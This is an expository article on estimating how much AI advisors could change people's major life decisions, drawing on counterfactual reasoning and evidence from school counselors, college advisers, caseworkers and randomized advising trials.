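# How Much AI Advisors Influence Major Life Decisions: Estimates from Human Advisors, Defaults and Early AI Studies

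## What it means for an advisor to change a decision

AI advisors are chatbots like ChatGPT, and similar systems, that people consult about personal decisions such as what to study, which job to take, how to invest or whether to leave a partner. People have long taken these questions to parents, friends and school counselors. EAB's *How Students View and Use AI in College Search* (2026) surveyed 5,095 American high school students. It found that 46% used AI tools to look into colleges by the end of 2025, up from 26% that spring, and that 18% had dropped a college from their list because of what an AI search turned up. EAB sells services to colleges, and its figures are self-reported. Even if accurate, they don't show how many students will go to a college they would not otherwise have chosen.

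Suppose a student tells a chatbot that she likes biology, worries about debt and wants to stay near her family, and asks which degree to choose. The chatbot suggests nursing and gives sensible reasons. She applies, gets in and enrolls. Whether the chatbot changed her decision depends on which degree she would have chosen if she had never asked, and there is no record of that. She cannot reliably say herself, because she only experienced making the choice with the advice. She may have an aunt who is a nurse, for example, and have been close to choosing nursing already.

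### Decisions that are costly to reverse

Her choice is a consequential personal decision, meaning a choice about one's own life that is hard to reverse and shapes later options. Decisions about a field of study, a job, a home, a pension or a marriage all qualify. Psychologists describe such decisions in similar terms. In *The transformative potential of decisions*, Hechtlinger, Leuker and Hertwig (2020) place them on three scales: how long the effects last, how well people can predict whether they will be better or worse off, and how likely the choice is to change the person who makes it.

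Camilleri (2023), in *An investigation of big life decisions*, asked 62 people what makes a decision big and drew ten elements from their answers, including that the decision is hard to undo and rules out many other options. The resulting list of 58 decision types includes choosing a major and choosing where to study. Camilleri's own definition also requires people to know, as they choose, that the outcome will matter. That is too strict for studying advice, because an employee can lose a lot of money to a badly chosen pension plan without noticing there was a choice.

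The size of a decision also affects how well the evidence applies to it. In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but breaks down for very small and very large ones. Oxford University Press (2021) explains her view with the example of a shopper who faces identical boxes of corn flakes. The shopper just picks one, and deliberating would be a mistake. Most experiments on advice use choices closer to picking corn flakes than to choosing a degree, and Camilleri doubts that small or hypothetical laboratory choices are good models for real major decisions.

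### Steering

Steering means causing someone to choose differently than they would have without the advice, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition borrows from a philosophical account of causation, best known from David Lewis, in which a cause is "something that makes a difference" compared with what would have happened without it. Lewis also allowed that a cause can make an event much more likely without guaranteeing it.

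"Without the advice" is incomplete, though, until we specify what the student would have done instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the view that causal claims implicitly compare what happened with a particular alternative. If the student had not asked the chatbot, she might have asked nobody, searched the web, or gone to her school counselor. The chatbot may have changed her decision a lot compared with asking nobody, but it made no difference compared with asking a counselor who would also have said nursing. Philosophers discuss the same structure using two assassins, one of whom fires while the other, seeing this, holds back. The first man killed the dictator, but the dictator would have died that day anyway. Someone assigning blame would focus on the man who fired, but someone estimating how many lives took a different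 course has to consider what the other man would have done.

Much of what chatbots do for people is informing rather than steering. Students told EAB, for example, that they asked about application fees and test requirements. Facts often leave a choice unchanged, but when a fact does change it, say because tuition is double what a student thought, that is steering, and quite possibly helps her. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish being convinced by an AI system's reasons from deferring to it, and regard only the first as supporting a person's growth. Both count as steering if they change the choice. Manipulation is narrower than steering, because it works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment.

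Other students wanted agreement. One told a chatbot that she wanted to stay in state, spend little and live at home, and it confirmed that a particular college was the right fit. This probably didn't change her decision. But agreement can change a decision when it replaces an objection the person would otherwise have heard. If a friend would have talked the student out of a bad plan, and she asked the chatbot instead, then its agreement affected what she decided. Cheng, who researches chatbots' tendency to side with users, worries that AI makes it easy to avoid friction with other people (quoted in Stanford University, 2026).

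Students also used chatbots to help carry out choices they had already made, for example to list deadlines or fix the grammar in an essay. This help counts as steering only if the student would otherwise have given up on the forms and not enrolled.

### Following advice and being changed by it

Suppose an advisor tells 100 people to retrain for a new occupation, and 75 do. The advice-following rate, the share who do what the advisor recommended, is 75%. If 60 of 100 similar people who received no advice also retrain, the advice changed 15 decisions. Four in five of the people who followed the advice would have retrained without it.

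The 15 is a net change. If the advice pushed 20 people into retraining and discouraged 5 others from it, the totals would be the same, but 25 decisions would have changed. The gap between the groups is 15 percentage points, the unit for a difference between two percentages. It is also a 25% increase on the original 60, and writers who want a bigger number tend to report it that way.

The invented figures are close to those Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. In their study, 75.6% of people who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot later said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had only chatted about hobbies.

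The 15-point gap is the effect of having an advisor at all. To measure how much it matters which advisor a person gets, researchers estimate advisor value added, which is how much better or worse people fare with one particular advisor than with the average advisor in the same setting. Either effect can be large when the other is zero. If every counselor at a school raises college attendance by 10 points, counseling has a large effect, but it makes no difference which counselor a student sees. If half the counselors raise attendance by 5 points and the other half lower it by 5, counseling has no effect on average, but seeing a counselor from the better half rather than the worse half raises attendance by 10 points. For AI, the effect of having an advisor is the difference between using a chatbot and using whatever people would have used instead, while value added compares one chatbot with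 another.

Researchers usually express the spread among advisors in standard deviations (SDs). If advisors' effects follow a bell curve, an advisor one SD above average is better than about 84% of advisors. The size of an SD depends on how much advisors differ, so a one-SD improvement in counselors may raise college attendance by half a percentage point where counselors are much alike and by several points where they vary widely.

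### How researchers find the missing comparison

In the example, the estimate of the advisor's effect depends on knowing that 60 people would retrain without advice. In ordinary life, nobody knows that number. Comparing people who consult chatbots with people who do not is a poor substitute, because those who ask may be more undecided or more ambitious than the rest, and would have chosen differently from them even without advice.

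Random assignment deals with this by using a lottery to decide who gets the advice. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, so a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the advice. Quasi-random assignment relies on a rule that someone made for other reasons but that sorts people almost as arbitrarily. For example, a school might assign students with surnames from A to F to one counselor and the rest to another. Surnames have little to do with ambition, so comparing the two groups is close to running an experiment. Research on counselors in Massachusetts uses assignment policies of this general kind.

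For some decisions, researchers can take a shortcut and record the choice before the advice arrives. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees chose a pension portfolio, saw an AI recommendation and then revised their choice. The typical reviser made only about half of the recommended adjustment. The method suits choices that people can make twice in one sitting, which excludes decisions like enrolling in a degree.

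Even when a clean lottery decides who is offered advice, some people ignore the offer. The effect of the offer is the average difference between everyone offered advice and everyone not offered it, including those who never used it. J-PAL, a research center that runs trials of social programs, treats this as the measure of what a program achieves under ordinary conditions, when not everyone uses it. The effect on users is the average difference the advice makes to those who take it up because of the offer. If an offer raises enrollment by 3 points and half the people offered advice use it, the effect on users is 3 divided by 0.5, or 6 points. This assumes that the offer had no effect on non-users, so the whole increase came from users.

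That step assumes that the offer affects people only through their use of the advice, which EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* calls the exclusion restriction. Suppose the invitation letter itself reminds students to apply, and adds 1 point among those who never open the advice. Then the offer's total effect on users is 5 points instead of 6, and part of those 5 points may also come from the letter.

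The division also assumes that nobody in the comparison group gets the advice, which is hard to ensure with chatbots. Suppose 70% of the offered group and 40% of the comparison group use one. If the offer discouraged nobody, it led only 30% of people to use a chatbot, and the same 3-point difference implies a 10-point effect on them. This estimate applies only to people who used a chatbot because of the offer. People who would have used one anyway, and people who would not use one even if offered it, may respond quite differently.

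### Where the definition strains

Some advice only speeds up a decision. An employee who would have resigned in June talks to a chatbot and resigns in March. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel example in which December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. Intuitively, the rain caused the delay but not the fire. Lewis's later theory was broader and counted influence on whether, when and how an event occurs as causation. For life decisions, it is sensible to treat the date as a separate choice and count it as consequential when it closes off options, as when someone quits before a bonus or misses an application deadline. Timing can also mislead researchers, who will see more resignations among the advised after three months but may find no difference after two years.

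Advice can also change a decision by leaving out an option. Suppose a chatbot lists five colleges and omits the one a student would otherwise have chosen. The list has changed her decision, even though she chose freely among the five, felt no pressure and would report no influence if asked. Advice-following rates don't measure this effect because there was no recommendation to follow. Surveys can measure only the options that students remember dropping. *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?* (Prothero, 2026) reports that a quarter of students in the EAB survey had stopped considering a particular major because of their AI research, while 17% were considering a new one.

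The hardest case is advice that changes what a person wants. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot rationally weigh some experiences, such as becoming a parent, in advance, because they cannot know what the experience will be like and because it will change their core preferences (summarized in Crockett 2026, *Transformative Experience*). Critics reply that testimony from people who have had the experience can be enough for a rational choice. If they are right, a relative or chatbot that passes on that testimony influences the decisions that people are least able to judge alone.

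Asking people afterwards whether they are glad does not settle these cases, as Pettigrew (2022) shows in *Nudging for changing selves*. Someone prefers to stay childless but knows that, after adopting, they would come to prefer life with the child. A government nudges them into adopting by changing how it presents the options, without removing any. Afterwards they are delighted and approve of the nudge, but only because it produced the preferences they now judge it by. Pettigrew argues that asking people both before and after does not solve the problem either. So satisfaction with a degree or a divorce is weak evidence that the advice behind it was good, and it is no evidence that the advice made no difference.

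People facing a major decision may have no settled preference for advice to overturn. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) considers someone whom a nudge leads to become a lawyer before they have worked out how to weigh their values or what kind of person to be. The worry is that the nudge settles part of who they are, which was theirs to decide. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, go further and ask whether people facing such decisions have any preferences to base them on.

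This objection doesn't rule out steering, because steering concerns what people choose rather than what they want. A person torn evenly between law and teaching would still have made some choice without advice. If advice raises the chance of choosing law from 50% to 70%, about 20 more out of every 100 such people will become lawyers. A trial could measure that increase, even though nobody could identify which 20 people chose law because of the advice.

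### Why human advisors and defaults serve as a yardstick

To test directly how AI advice affects students' choice of degree, researchers would offer it to some students by lottery, withhold it from others, and compare the degrees the two groups earned years later. Few studies have come close to this, because chatbots are recent, students in any comparison group can use one on their phones, and the model being tested may be obsolete before the first cohort graduates.

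Researchers have measured the influence of human advisors much better than that of AI advisors. Schools have assigned counselors to students almost at random, trials have offered advising to some applicants and not to others, and enrollment records let researchers follow the results for years. Studies of defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing, show how much consequential choices change when nobody argues for an option. A chatbot resembles a counselor when it gives reasons and a default when its first suggestion is the easiest one to accept. It may turn out to influence decisions less than a counselor, who can phone a student who has stopped responding, or more, because it is available at any hour and has no caseload. But the estimates for human advisors concern the same kinds of decisions, in the same units, so they can be used to check guesses about AI.

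## How much it matters which counselor a student gets

High school counselors in the United States arrange course schedules, advise students on colleges and careers, and deal with personal and disciplinary problems. A typical counselor has around 250 students and spends about 30% of the working week on college admission advice. *Beyond Teachers* (Mulhern, 2019) produced the first estimates of how much counselors differ in their effects on students. It followed 142,161 Massachusetts students, who shared 510 counselors, through high school and into college. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Mulhern, 2023) uses more students and changes some of the results.

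### Assignment by last name

About a third of public high schools in Massachusetts assign counselors by the first letter or two of a student's last name. The state keeps no record of which student had which counselor, so Mulhern searched archived school websites, where schools post these rules for families. She found 131 schools with rules for at least two graduating classes, and filled in missing years from the years around them. These schools have fewer low-income and non-white students than the state as a whole, partly because very few Boston schools posted such rules.

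Last names carry some information about ethnicity and family background, so students at the start of the alphabet may have different prospects from those at the end. Mulhern therefore subtracted the statewide average difference for each initial letter. She could do this because schools split the alphabet in different places, so a student named Garcia can get the first counselor at one school and the second at another. She also controlled for the student's school, graduating class, race, gender, family income, eighth-grade test scores and attendance, and any special services received.

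The control for letters matters a lot. The *Online Appendix for "Beyond Teachers"* (Mulhern, 2023) uses seventh-grade test scores to predict which students would attend a four-year college, then checks whether the counselors who looked most effective had students with better prospects. Without the control for letters, they did, with predicted attendance 0.23 points higher for each extra point of estimated counselor effect. With the control, the relationship was indistinguishable from zero.

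The 2019 version includes a placebo test using eighth-grade test scores, which high school counselors could not have affected because students took the tests before meeting them. Any "counselor effect" on those scores would mean that stronger students were ending up with particular counselors. Mulhern estimated the spread of such effects at zero for both math and reading. In a check in the 2023 appendix, a counselor's record predicted graduation among students whose names fell in that counselor's alphabetical range, but not among schoolmates whose names fell one to six letters outside it.

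Mulhern could see which counselor a student was supposed to have, but not whether the student switched counselors or ever met with one. Her estimates therefore measure the effect of being assigned to a counselor, and they probably understate the effect on students who use one.

### Separating a counselor's effect from luck

Suppose 35 of a counselor's 60 graduating students go to a four-year college, when we would expect 32 based on their backgrounds. The three extra students could easily be due to luck. Raw averages make counselors look more different than they are, because luck adds to the real differences between them.

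Mulhern dealt with this by fitting a mixed model, which assumes that counselor effects follow a bell curve and estimates the width of that curve directly. After the controls, the model divides what remains of each student's outcome as follows:

remaining difference = lasting counselor effect + effect of that counselor's particular class + individual difference

Lasting counselor effects on four-year college attendance have a standard deviation (SD) of 1.7 percentage points. Class effects, which cover anything that raised or lowered attendance among one counselor's students in a single year, have an SD of 2.8 points. Differences between individual students have an SD of 40.8 points, mostly because each student either attends or doesn't.

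To estimate how good a particular counselor is, Mulhern then "shrinks" the counselor's raw record toward the average. The less reliable the record, the more it shrinks. If every class is the same size, the formula is:

shrunken estimate = raw estimate × *C* / (*C* + *N*), where *N* = (*Y* + *S* / *n*) / *T*

Here *C* is the variance (the squared SD) of lasting counselor effects, *Y* is the variance of class effects, *S* is the variance of individual differences, *n* is the number of students per class and *T* is the number of classes. For example, a counselor might have four classes of 60 students who attend four-year colleges at a rate 4 percentage points above expectation. *C* is 1.7², or 2.9, and *Y* is 2.8², or 7.8. *S* is 40.8², or about 1,665, and dividing it by 60 gives 27.7. *N* is therefore (7.8 + 27.7) / 4, or 8.9. The best estimate of the counselor's effect is the 4-point lead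 multiplied by 2.9 / (2.9 + 8.9), or about a quarter, which gives about 1 point.

If the counselor had the same record over twelve classes, the estimate would be about 2 points. Larger classes would help less than more years, because a class effect is shared by all of a counselor's students in that year.

Testing a counselor's rating on the same class used to produce it would still be circular, because a class that did well by chance would both raise the rating and appear to confirm it. Mulhern avoided this by predicting each class's outcomes only from the counselor's students in other years. If the predictions are right on average, a counselor predicted to raise graduation by 1 point should raise it by 1 point. The 2019 figure was 0.95 and the 2023 figure was 1.11, both close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference.

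She also reassigned counselors at random within schools and years 100 times, and reran the model each time. With random assignments the SD should be about zero, but the estimates for high school graduation averaged 0.9 points. They never exceeded 1.3, compared with 2.0 for the real counselors. So counselors do differ, but the true SD for graduation may be a little under 2 points, because the method tends to show some spread even where there is none. The evidence is weaker for staying in college, where about two of the 100 random assignments produced a larger SD than the real assignments did.

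### How large the differences are

The table compares the two versions, with all effects in percentage points. The SDs from 2019 show how much counselors differ on each outcome separately. The last two columns show how much students gain from a counselor who is one SD above average on an index that combines the outcomes. These two columns measure the same thing, so they are the fair comparison between versions.

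| Outcome | Share of students (2019) | SD of counselor effects (2019) | Gain from a counselor one SD better overall (2019) | The same gain (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates from high school | 87% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Attends any college | 67% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Attends a four-year college | 54% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Returns for a second year | 57% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Takes the SAT | 67% | 4.2 | not reported | 3.5 |

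The original estimates held up well, and most rose slightly. The 2023 appendix gives a figure for the SAT, the admission test, that more closely matches the 2019 SD. A counselor one SD better at getting students to take the test raised the share taking it by 4.0 percentage points.

The average counselor in the 2019 sample had 61 students in each grade, so an extra 1.7 points of four-year attendance is about one more student a year. If the effects follow a bell curve, two counselors picked at random from the same school would differ by about 1.9 points on average, and a counselor at the 90th percentile would raise four-year attendance by about 4.4 points more than one at the 10th. Mulhern notes that these effects are similar to those of teachers. In one study she cites, a third- to eighth-grade teacher one SD above average raised college attendance by 0.8 points.

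The 2-point figure is less certain for other places. Mulhern repeated the analysis in Wake County, North Carolina, where all the traditional high schools assign counselors by last name. Her 2019 estimate of the SD there was 1.5 points for high school graduation, but in the 2023 appendix it is 5.9 points. A revision that large suggests that the Wake County data can't provide a precise estimate. The Massachusetts figure also depends on the sample. The gain in graduation is 1.4 points among students whose assignments she never had to fill in, and 3.8 points among those whose assignments she observed in at least one year. Reweighting the sample to match the state's students gives 2.5 points. Counselors' effects probably vary somewhat more across the country than in the headline estimates, since Mulhern's schools were better off than most.

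Supervisors don't seem to know which counselors are effective. Among 53 Wake County counselors, principals' ratings had almost no correlation with value added on any measure of graduation or college attendance. Principals may be rating other parts of the job, such as leadership, but their ratings wouldn't help a student choose between counselors.

### What differences between counselors leave out

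All these figures compare counselors within the same school, so they leave out any effect those counselors have in common, including any advantage one school's counseling department has over another's. Mulhern cites a study by Barr and Castleman of 30 counselors in an after-school program who differed little in effectiveness, perhaps because they all followed the same detailed protocol. A program like that could change many students' decisions even if value added barely differed from one counselor to the next.

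The spread can also overstate the influence of advice, because counselors also place students in classes, enforce discipline and approve graduation petitions. In the 2019 version, the standard deviation of counselors' effects on whether a student is ever suspended was 2.8 percentage points, in a sample where 13% of students were suspended at least once. If a counselor's students graduate more often because the counselor suspends fewer of them, the difference counts toward the counselor's value added even though it didn't come from advice.

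Estimating the average effect from the spread requires a further assumption. If even a counselor two SDs below average doesn't lower four-year attendance compared with having no counselor, the average counselor must raise it by at least 3.4 points. But a counselor can also talk a student out of applying, and Mulhern's data don't rule out that many do.

Her evidence on caseloads comes closer to measuring the effect of counseling itself, but only the effect of slightly more counseling. Hiring one more counselor at the average Massachusetts high school would cut caseloads by 74 students. By her larger estimates, that would raise graduation and four-year college attendance by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, though other methods gave smaller estimates. Trials that offer advising by lottery directly measure the effect of having an advisor.

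If most people consult a few similar chatbots, the differences between AI advisors may be an especially poor guide to the effect of having an AI advisor at all.

### Whose decisions change, and which ones

In the 2019 version, the gains went almost entirely to students with below-average eighth-grade scores. A counselor one standard deviation better overall raised these students' high school graduation rate by 3.4 percentage points, and their rates of attending any college and a four-year college by 2.5 points each. Students with above-average scores had no measurable gains on these outcomes. Low-income students gained 3.4 points on graduation and 2.9 on college attendance, compared with 0.8 and 0.3 for other students. This is partly because 95% of the higher-scoring students graduate anyway, which leaves few for a counselor to help. Mulhern's other explanation is that low-income and low-scoring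 students are less likely to have parents or acquaintances who can tell them about college.

The pattern for test scores is weaker in the 2023 appendix. The top third of students now gain too, by 0.6 points on graduation and 1.2 on college attendance, though the bottom third still gain far more on graduation. Mulhern also scored each counselor separately for each group, instead of using one score for all students. A counselor who was one SD better with high achievers raised their college attendance by 3.4 points, and one who was one SD better with low achievers raised theirs by 3.2. So the choice of counselor does seem to matter for high achievers, but the counselors who help them most are often not the ones who help low achievers most. With this method, the effect is still larger for low-income students (4.0 points) than for others (2.5), which fits the idea that counselors matter most to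 people with nobody else to ask.

Attendance rates don't capture much of what counselors do for students who were going to college anyway. A counselor who persuades ten students to choose one four-year college over another changes ten important decisions without changing the attendance rate. Mulhern partly captured this influence by looking at the type of college students attended. The SD of counselor effects was 1.5 points on attending a selective college and 1 point on the graduation rate of the college a student chose (with students who didn't go counted as zero). She didn't measure how often counselors move students between similar colleges, so total steering must be larger than any of these numbers.

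Counselors had a smaller effect on field of study. In 2019, the SD of their effects on majoring in science, technology, engineering or math (STEM) was 0.8 points, and about 30% of students chose one of these majors. In the 2023 appendix, students of a counselor one SD better overall were 0.5 points more likely to major in STEM, a marginally significant difference. They were also 0.6 points more likely to major in a health field and 0.7 points less likely to major in business or communications. These comparisons cover only students who went to college. Better counselors also change who goes, so some of the differences may come from the extra students rather than from anyone switching majors.

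Counselors also seem to pull students toward colleges like their own. Mulhern found that students whose counselor had attended an elite college were about 2 percentage points more likely to attend one themselves. Counselors from public colleges shifted students toward public colleges, and those from large colleges shifted them toward large ones. She suggests in *Better School Counselors, Better Outcomes* (Education Next, 2020), a summary for general readers, that counselors draw on their own college experience when recommending colleges. This is some of the study's most direct evidence of steering, because a student's interests are unlikely to depend on where the counselor went to college. But the evidence is fairly weak, since only about a fifth of counselors had reported their education, and those who went to elite colleges may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

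In the 2019 estimates, students whose counselor had a bachelor's degree from a Massachusetts college were 2.5 percentage points more likely to graduate from high school, possibly because such counselors knew the local options better. The 2023 appendix puts the difference at 1.3 points. Having a counselor of the same race also helped in Massachusetts, where non-white students were 3.8 points more likely to graduate if their counselor was non-white, according to the 2019 estimates. Mulhern found no such benefit in Wake County.

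### Information and direct help

A counselor could get more students into college by helping them do better in school, or by telling them about their options and helping them apply. To find out which, Mulhern scored counselors on their effects on grades and tests, on attendance and behavior, on preparation for college (such as taking the SAT) and on the selectivity of the colleges students chose. She then checked which scores predicted how far later students went in their education.

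Counselors' scores for preparing students for college were the strongest predictor of high school graduation. Holding the other scores fixed, a counselor one standard deviation better at college preparation raised graduation by 1.9 percentage points and college attendance by 1.1. The selectivity score predicted college attendance about as well. Counselors who were better at improving behavior did not get more students through high school or into college. Counselors barely differed in their effects on grades and tenth-grade test scores.

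This is good evidence that counselors don't work mainly by improving academic skills, but weaker evidence for what they do instead. Students who attend no college count as zero on the selectivity measure, so a counselor who gets more students into any college scores better on it. Taking the SAT is itself a step in applying. Mulhern also could not separate the effects of information, direct help and encouragement. In the larger 2023 sample, a counselor one SD better overall raised an index of grades and test scores by 0.02 SDs, so counselors do have a small effect on skills. The abstract of the published version accordingly makes the milder claim that counselors affect students more through information and assistance than through skills.

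Some of a counselor's effect may come from help that only a counselor can give. Counselors obtain SAT fee waivers for students and write recommendation letters, which 62% of colleges give at least moderate weight. A chatbot can explain how a fee waiver works, but the student still has to get it from the counselor. Software such as Naviance, a college-planning website that Mulhern has studied separately, can supply much of the information. If most of the 2 points comes from waivers, letters and forms, the effect of counselors is a poor guide to the effect of information from a chatbot.

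### College advisers, caseworkers and financial advisers

Canaan, Deeb and Mouganie (2020), in *Advisor Value-Added and Student Outcomes*, studied the American University of Beirut, where assignment was closer to random. Administrators there list new students by ID number or last name, put the advisers in random order, and match the two lists one by one. The sample was 3,857 first-year students and 38 advisers, all professors. Students were much more certain to meet their adviser than in Massachusetts, because they had to do so at least once a semester and couldn't register for courses without a code that the adviser gave out at the meeting.

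Canaan and colleagues measured an adviser's value added by the first-year grades of the adviser's students in other years. An adviser one SD above average raised grades by 5.7% of an SD, or about half a point on a 100-point scale. Such an adviser also raised the four-year graduation rate by 5.5%, or roughly 2.5 percentage points from a base of about 46%, but had no significant effect on whether students continued after the first year.

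The effects on field of study were even larger. High-ability students with an adviser one SD above average were about 4 points more likely to enroll in a STEM major, and about 4 points more likely to graduate with one. The increase in enrollment was 4.9 points for women and 3.2 for men. The abstract of the published version, *Adviser Value Added and Student Outcomes* (Canaan, Deeb and Mouganie, 2022), reports the same pattern. These effects are several times the effect on majors in Massachusetts, but the settings are very different. High school counselors may mention majors in passing, years before students choose one, while one of the Beirut advisers' main tasks is to help students pick a major by the end of their first year.

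The 4 points shouldn't all be attributed to persuasion, because an adviser who helps a student get better grades may make her eligible for a major she already wanted. Science majors at the university require particular courses, and some set a minimum grade. Engineering asks for a first-year average of 80, while the typical student has 76.5. Canaan and colleagues attribute most of the longer-term effects to better first-year grades, and they rule out that effective advisers were sending students to easier courses. The effect in Beirut therefore seems to come from improved academic performance, which mattered little in Massachusetts. Canaan and colleagues also suggest that differences in adviser quality may explain why some trials of college advising found large benefits and others found none.

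Employment offices provide a similar test with adults. Cederlöf, Söderström and Vikström (2021), in *What Makes a Good Caseworker?*, used the fact that many Swedish offices assign job seekers to caseworkers by date of birth. They found sizable differences between caseworkers in how well their clients did at finding work. Neither a caseworker's cognitive ability nor their own past unemployment predicted these differences. Like counselors, caseworkers have powers that a chatbot lacks, such as referring people to training programs, so these differences reflect more than advice.

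Financial advisers may have the strongest influence of all. In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) studied Canadian households and found that who a client's adviser was explained considerably more of the variation in portfolio risk than the client's age, risk tolerance, investment horizon and financial knowledge combined. Advisers' own portfolios also strongly predicted their clients', much as counselors' own colleges predicted where their students went. Clients choose their advisers, so some of this could be cautious people picking cautious advisers. But because some clients changed advisers, the researchers could control for fixed differences between clients, and the adviser still mattered a great deal.

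By the same measure, school counselors make very little difference. In Mulhern's 2019 model, lasting differences between counselors account for less than 0.2% of the variation in four-year college attendance that remains after the controls. The share is small partly because attendance is a yes-or-no outcome, which always leaves a lot of individual variation unexplained. It is probably also small because students hand over less of the decision than financial advisers' clients do. A client can accept a whole portfolio by signing a form, while a student still has to get the grades, win admission, find the money and turn up in September, and the counselor controls very little of that.

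## What changes when people are given an advisor at all

Lottery trials measure the effect of having an advisor at all, which comparisons between counselors leave out. They have tested help ranging from a letter in the mail to 15 hours of meetings. The largest effect was about 41 percentage points, and several were close to zero.

### Hours of one-to-one help

The organization Bottom Line advises low-income high school students in a few American cities. Its full-time advisors each have 50 to 60 students. During a student's last year of high school, the student and advisor meet for an hour every three or four weeks to choose colleges, complete applications, apply for financial aid and compare offers. *Increasing Degree Attainment Among Low-Income Students* (Barr and Castleman, 2025) reports a study in which a lottery decided which of 2,422 eligible applicants in Massachusetts and New York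 were offered an advisor. Of the students offered one, 97% had some contact with their advisor, so the effect of the offer is nearly the same as the effect on students who used it.

Among students who lost the lottery, 47.1% earned a bachelor's degree within five years of leaving high school. The offer of an advisor raised that by 7.6 percentage points. For the first of the two graduating classes, which Barr and Castleman could follow for six years, the gain was 9.6 points. Attendance at four-year colleges rose by 9.1 points, partly because advisors drew students away from two-year colleges. These gains came on top of the help students already had, as 44% were working with another college advising organization when they applied.

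The trial provides unusually direct evidence of steering, because every applicant listed the colleges that interested them before the lottery. Depending on the measure, between a third and two-thirds of applicants had a list that looked like a mistake, such as one that included an expensive college where few students graduate. Advisors raised the chance of earning a degree by 3 to 4 percentage points more for students whose lists were one standard deviation worse than average than for students with average lists. Advisors also steered students toward Bottom Line's target colleges, where enrollment rose by 10 percentage points.

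Bottom Line keeps advising students who enroll at those target colleges, so the extra degrees might have come from support during college. Barr and Castleman think most came from the choice of college. They used machine learning to predict which students' college choices an advisor would improve most, and found that the same students tended to have the largest gains in degree completion. By their estimate, better colleges account for about 70% of the gain, and continued advising for less than a tenth. The 70% is less certain than the 7.6 points, because it would also include the effect of anything else that advisors improved for the same students.

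Carrell and Sacerdote (2017), in *Why Do College-Going Interventions Work?*, worked with students who were much more likely to miss out on college altogether. Counselors at 20 New Hampshire high schools nominated seniors who had expressed interest in college but, by midwinter, had done little or nothing about applying. Dartmouth undergraduates then visited students chosen by lottery every week until their applications were in. They outlined essays with the students, requested transcripts, started the financial aid form and paid the fees on the spot.

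The offer of coaching raised college enrollment by 6.0 percentage points, from 43.8%. Fewer than half the students accepted it, and the effect on those who did was 13.3 points. Almost all of the gain came from women, whose enrollment rose by 14.6 points, or about 30 points among those who accepted. For men, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Carrell and Sacerdote suggest this is partly because young men in New Hampshire earn about as much with a high school diploma as with one to three years of college. More men than women also said they had a job they preferred to college. If this explanation is right, the coaches had little influence on people who already had an alternative they liked.

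The clearest case of advisors changing a major decision is about where families live. *Creating Moves to Opportunity* (Bergman, Chetty and colleagues, 2024) studied low-income families in the Seattle area who were about to receive a housing voucher, worth $1,540 a month on average. Most families like these rent in neighborhoods where children from poor families grow up to earn relatively little, even though better neighborhoods nearby cost about the same. The first of two trials offered half the families a "navigator", who spent about six hours helping them look for a home. Families could use the voucher anywhere in the area, but navigators only helped with moves to "high-opportunity" neighborhoods, roughly the top third by how well poor children later do.

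Offering families a navigator raised the share who moved to a high-opportunity neighborhood from 15.4% to 53.2%, so it changed the kind of neighborhood that at least 38 of every 100 families moved to. Three years later, 58.6% of the families offered a navigator lived in a high-opportunity neighborhood, compared with 22.4% of the others. They were also more satisfied with where they lived, but the fact that they stayed when they could have left is stronger evidence that the move suited them.

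The navigators did much more than advise, though. They recruited landlords, carried out the required inspections and gave families an average of $1,057 for deposits and fees. Nearly half of the families who moved to a high-opportunity neighborhood got their home through a landlord the navigators had found. The 38 points are therefore the combined effect of advice, brokering and cash.

### Remote and group advising

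Remote advising is closer to what a chatbot offers. In *Virtual Advising for High-Achieving High School Students*, Gurantz, Pender and colleagues (2020) studied 16,256 low- and middle-income students with test scores in the top 10% nationally, and offered three-quarters of them an advisor who worked by text, phone, email and video. The 23 advisors had about 235 students each and encouraged them to choose from about 290 colleges with graduation rates above 70%.

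The offer had no effect on whether students went to college, which is unsurprising given that 87% of the comparison group went anyway. It raised attendance at the recommended colleges by 2.7 percentage points, from about 50%. Since 44% of students took up the offer, Gurantz and colleagues estimated the effect on users at 6.1 points. Low-income students also got four free score reports to send to colleges, but these are unlikely to explain the increase, because attendance rose just as much among middle-income students, who didn't get them. The average graduation rate of the colleges students attended rose by only 0.8 points.

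A Chilean trial had larger effects with little contact. The trial, reported in *Brief yet Effective* (Barrios-Fernández, Eluchans-Errázuriz and Ramírez-Espinoza, 2026), took place in 229 vocational high schools, whose students are mostly from poor families. Counselors met with groups of four students for four one-hour sessions during the school day to discuss goals, types of degree, the financial aid form and how to apply. Offering the sessions raised enrollment in higher education by 7 percentage points, or 13%. Two years later, the share of students who had enrolled straight after school and were still enrolled or had graduated was 4.7 percentage points higher.

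The trial included 26,853 students, but only 814 were assigned to counseling, so the 7-point estimate is less precise than the total sample size suggests. About 60% of the 814 came to at least one session and 22% came to all four. If the whole effect came from students who attended at least once, it would be nearly 12 points for them. Barrios-Fernández and colleagues don't make this calculation, because attendance varied so much and students may have influenced one another.

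### Advising that changed little

Some well-run programs had no effect. Georgia State University developed one called MAAPS, in which dedicated advisors help college students plan their degrees and receive an alert when a student goes off track. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS)* summarizes a test with 10,946 low-income or first-generation students at 11 universities. After six years, 70% of students had a degree in both the MAAPS group and the comparison group, which received its universities' usual advising. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding more advising, not the effect of having an advisor at all. It also doesn't establish whether MAAPS changed what students studied, because its main outcomes were staying enrolled and graduating.

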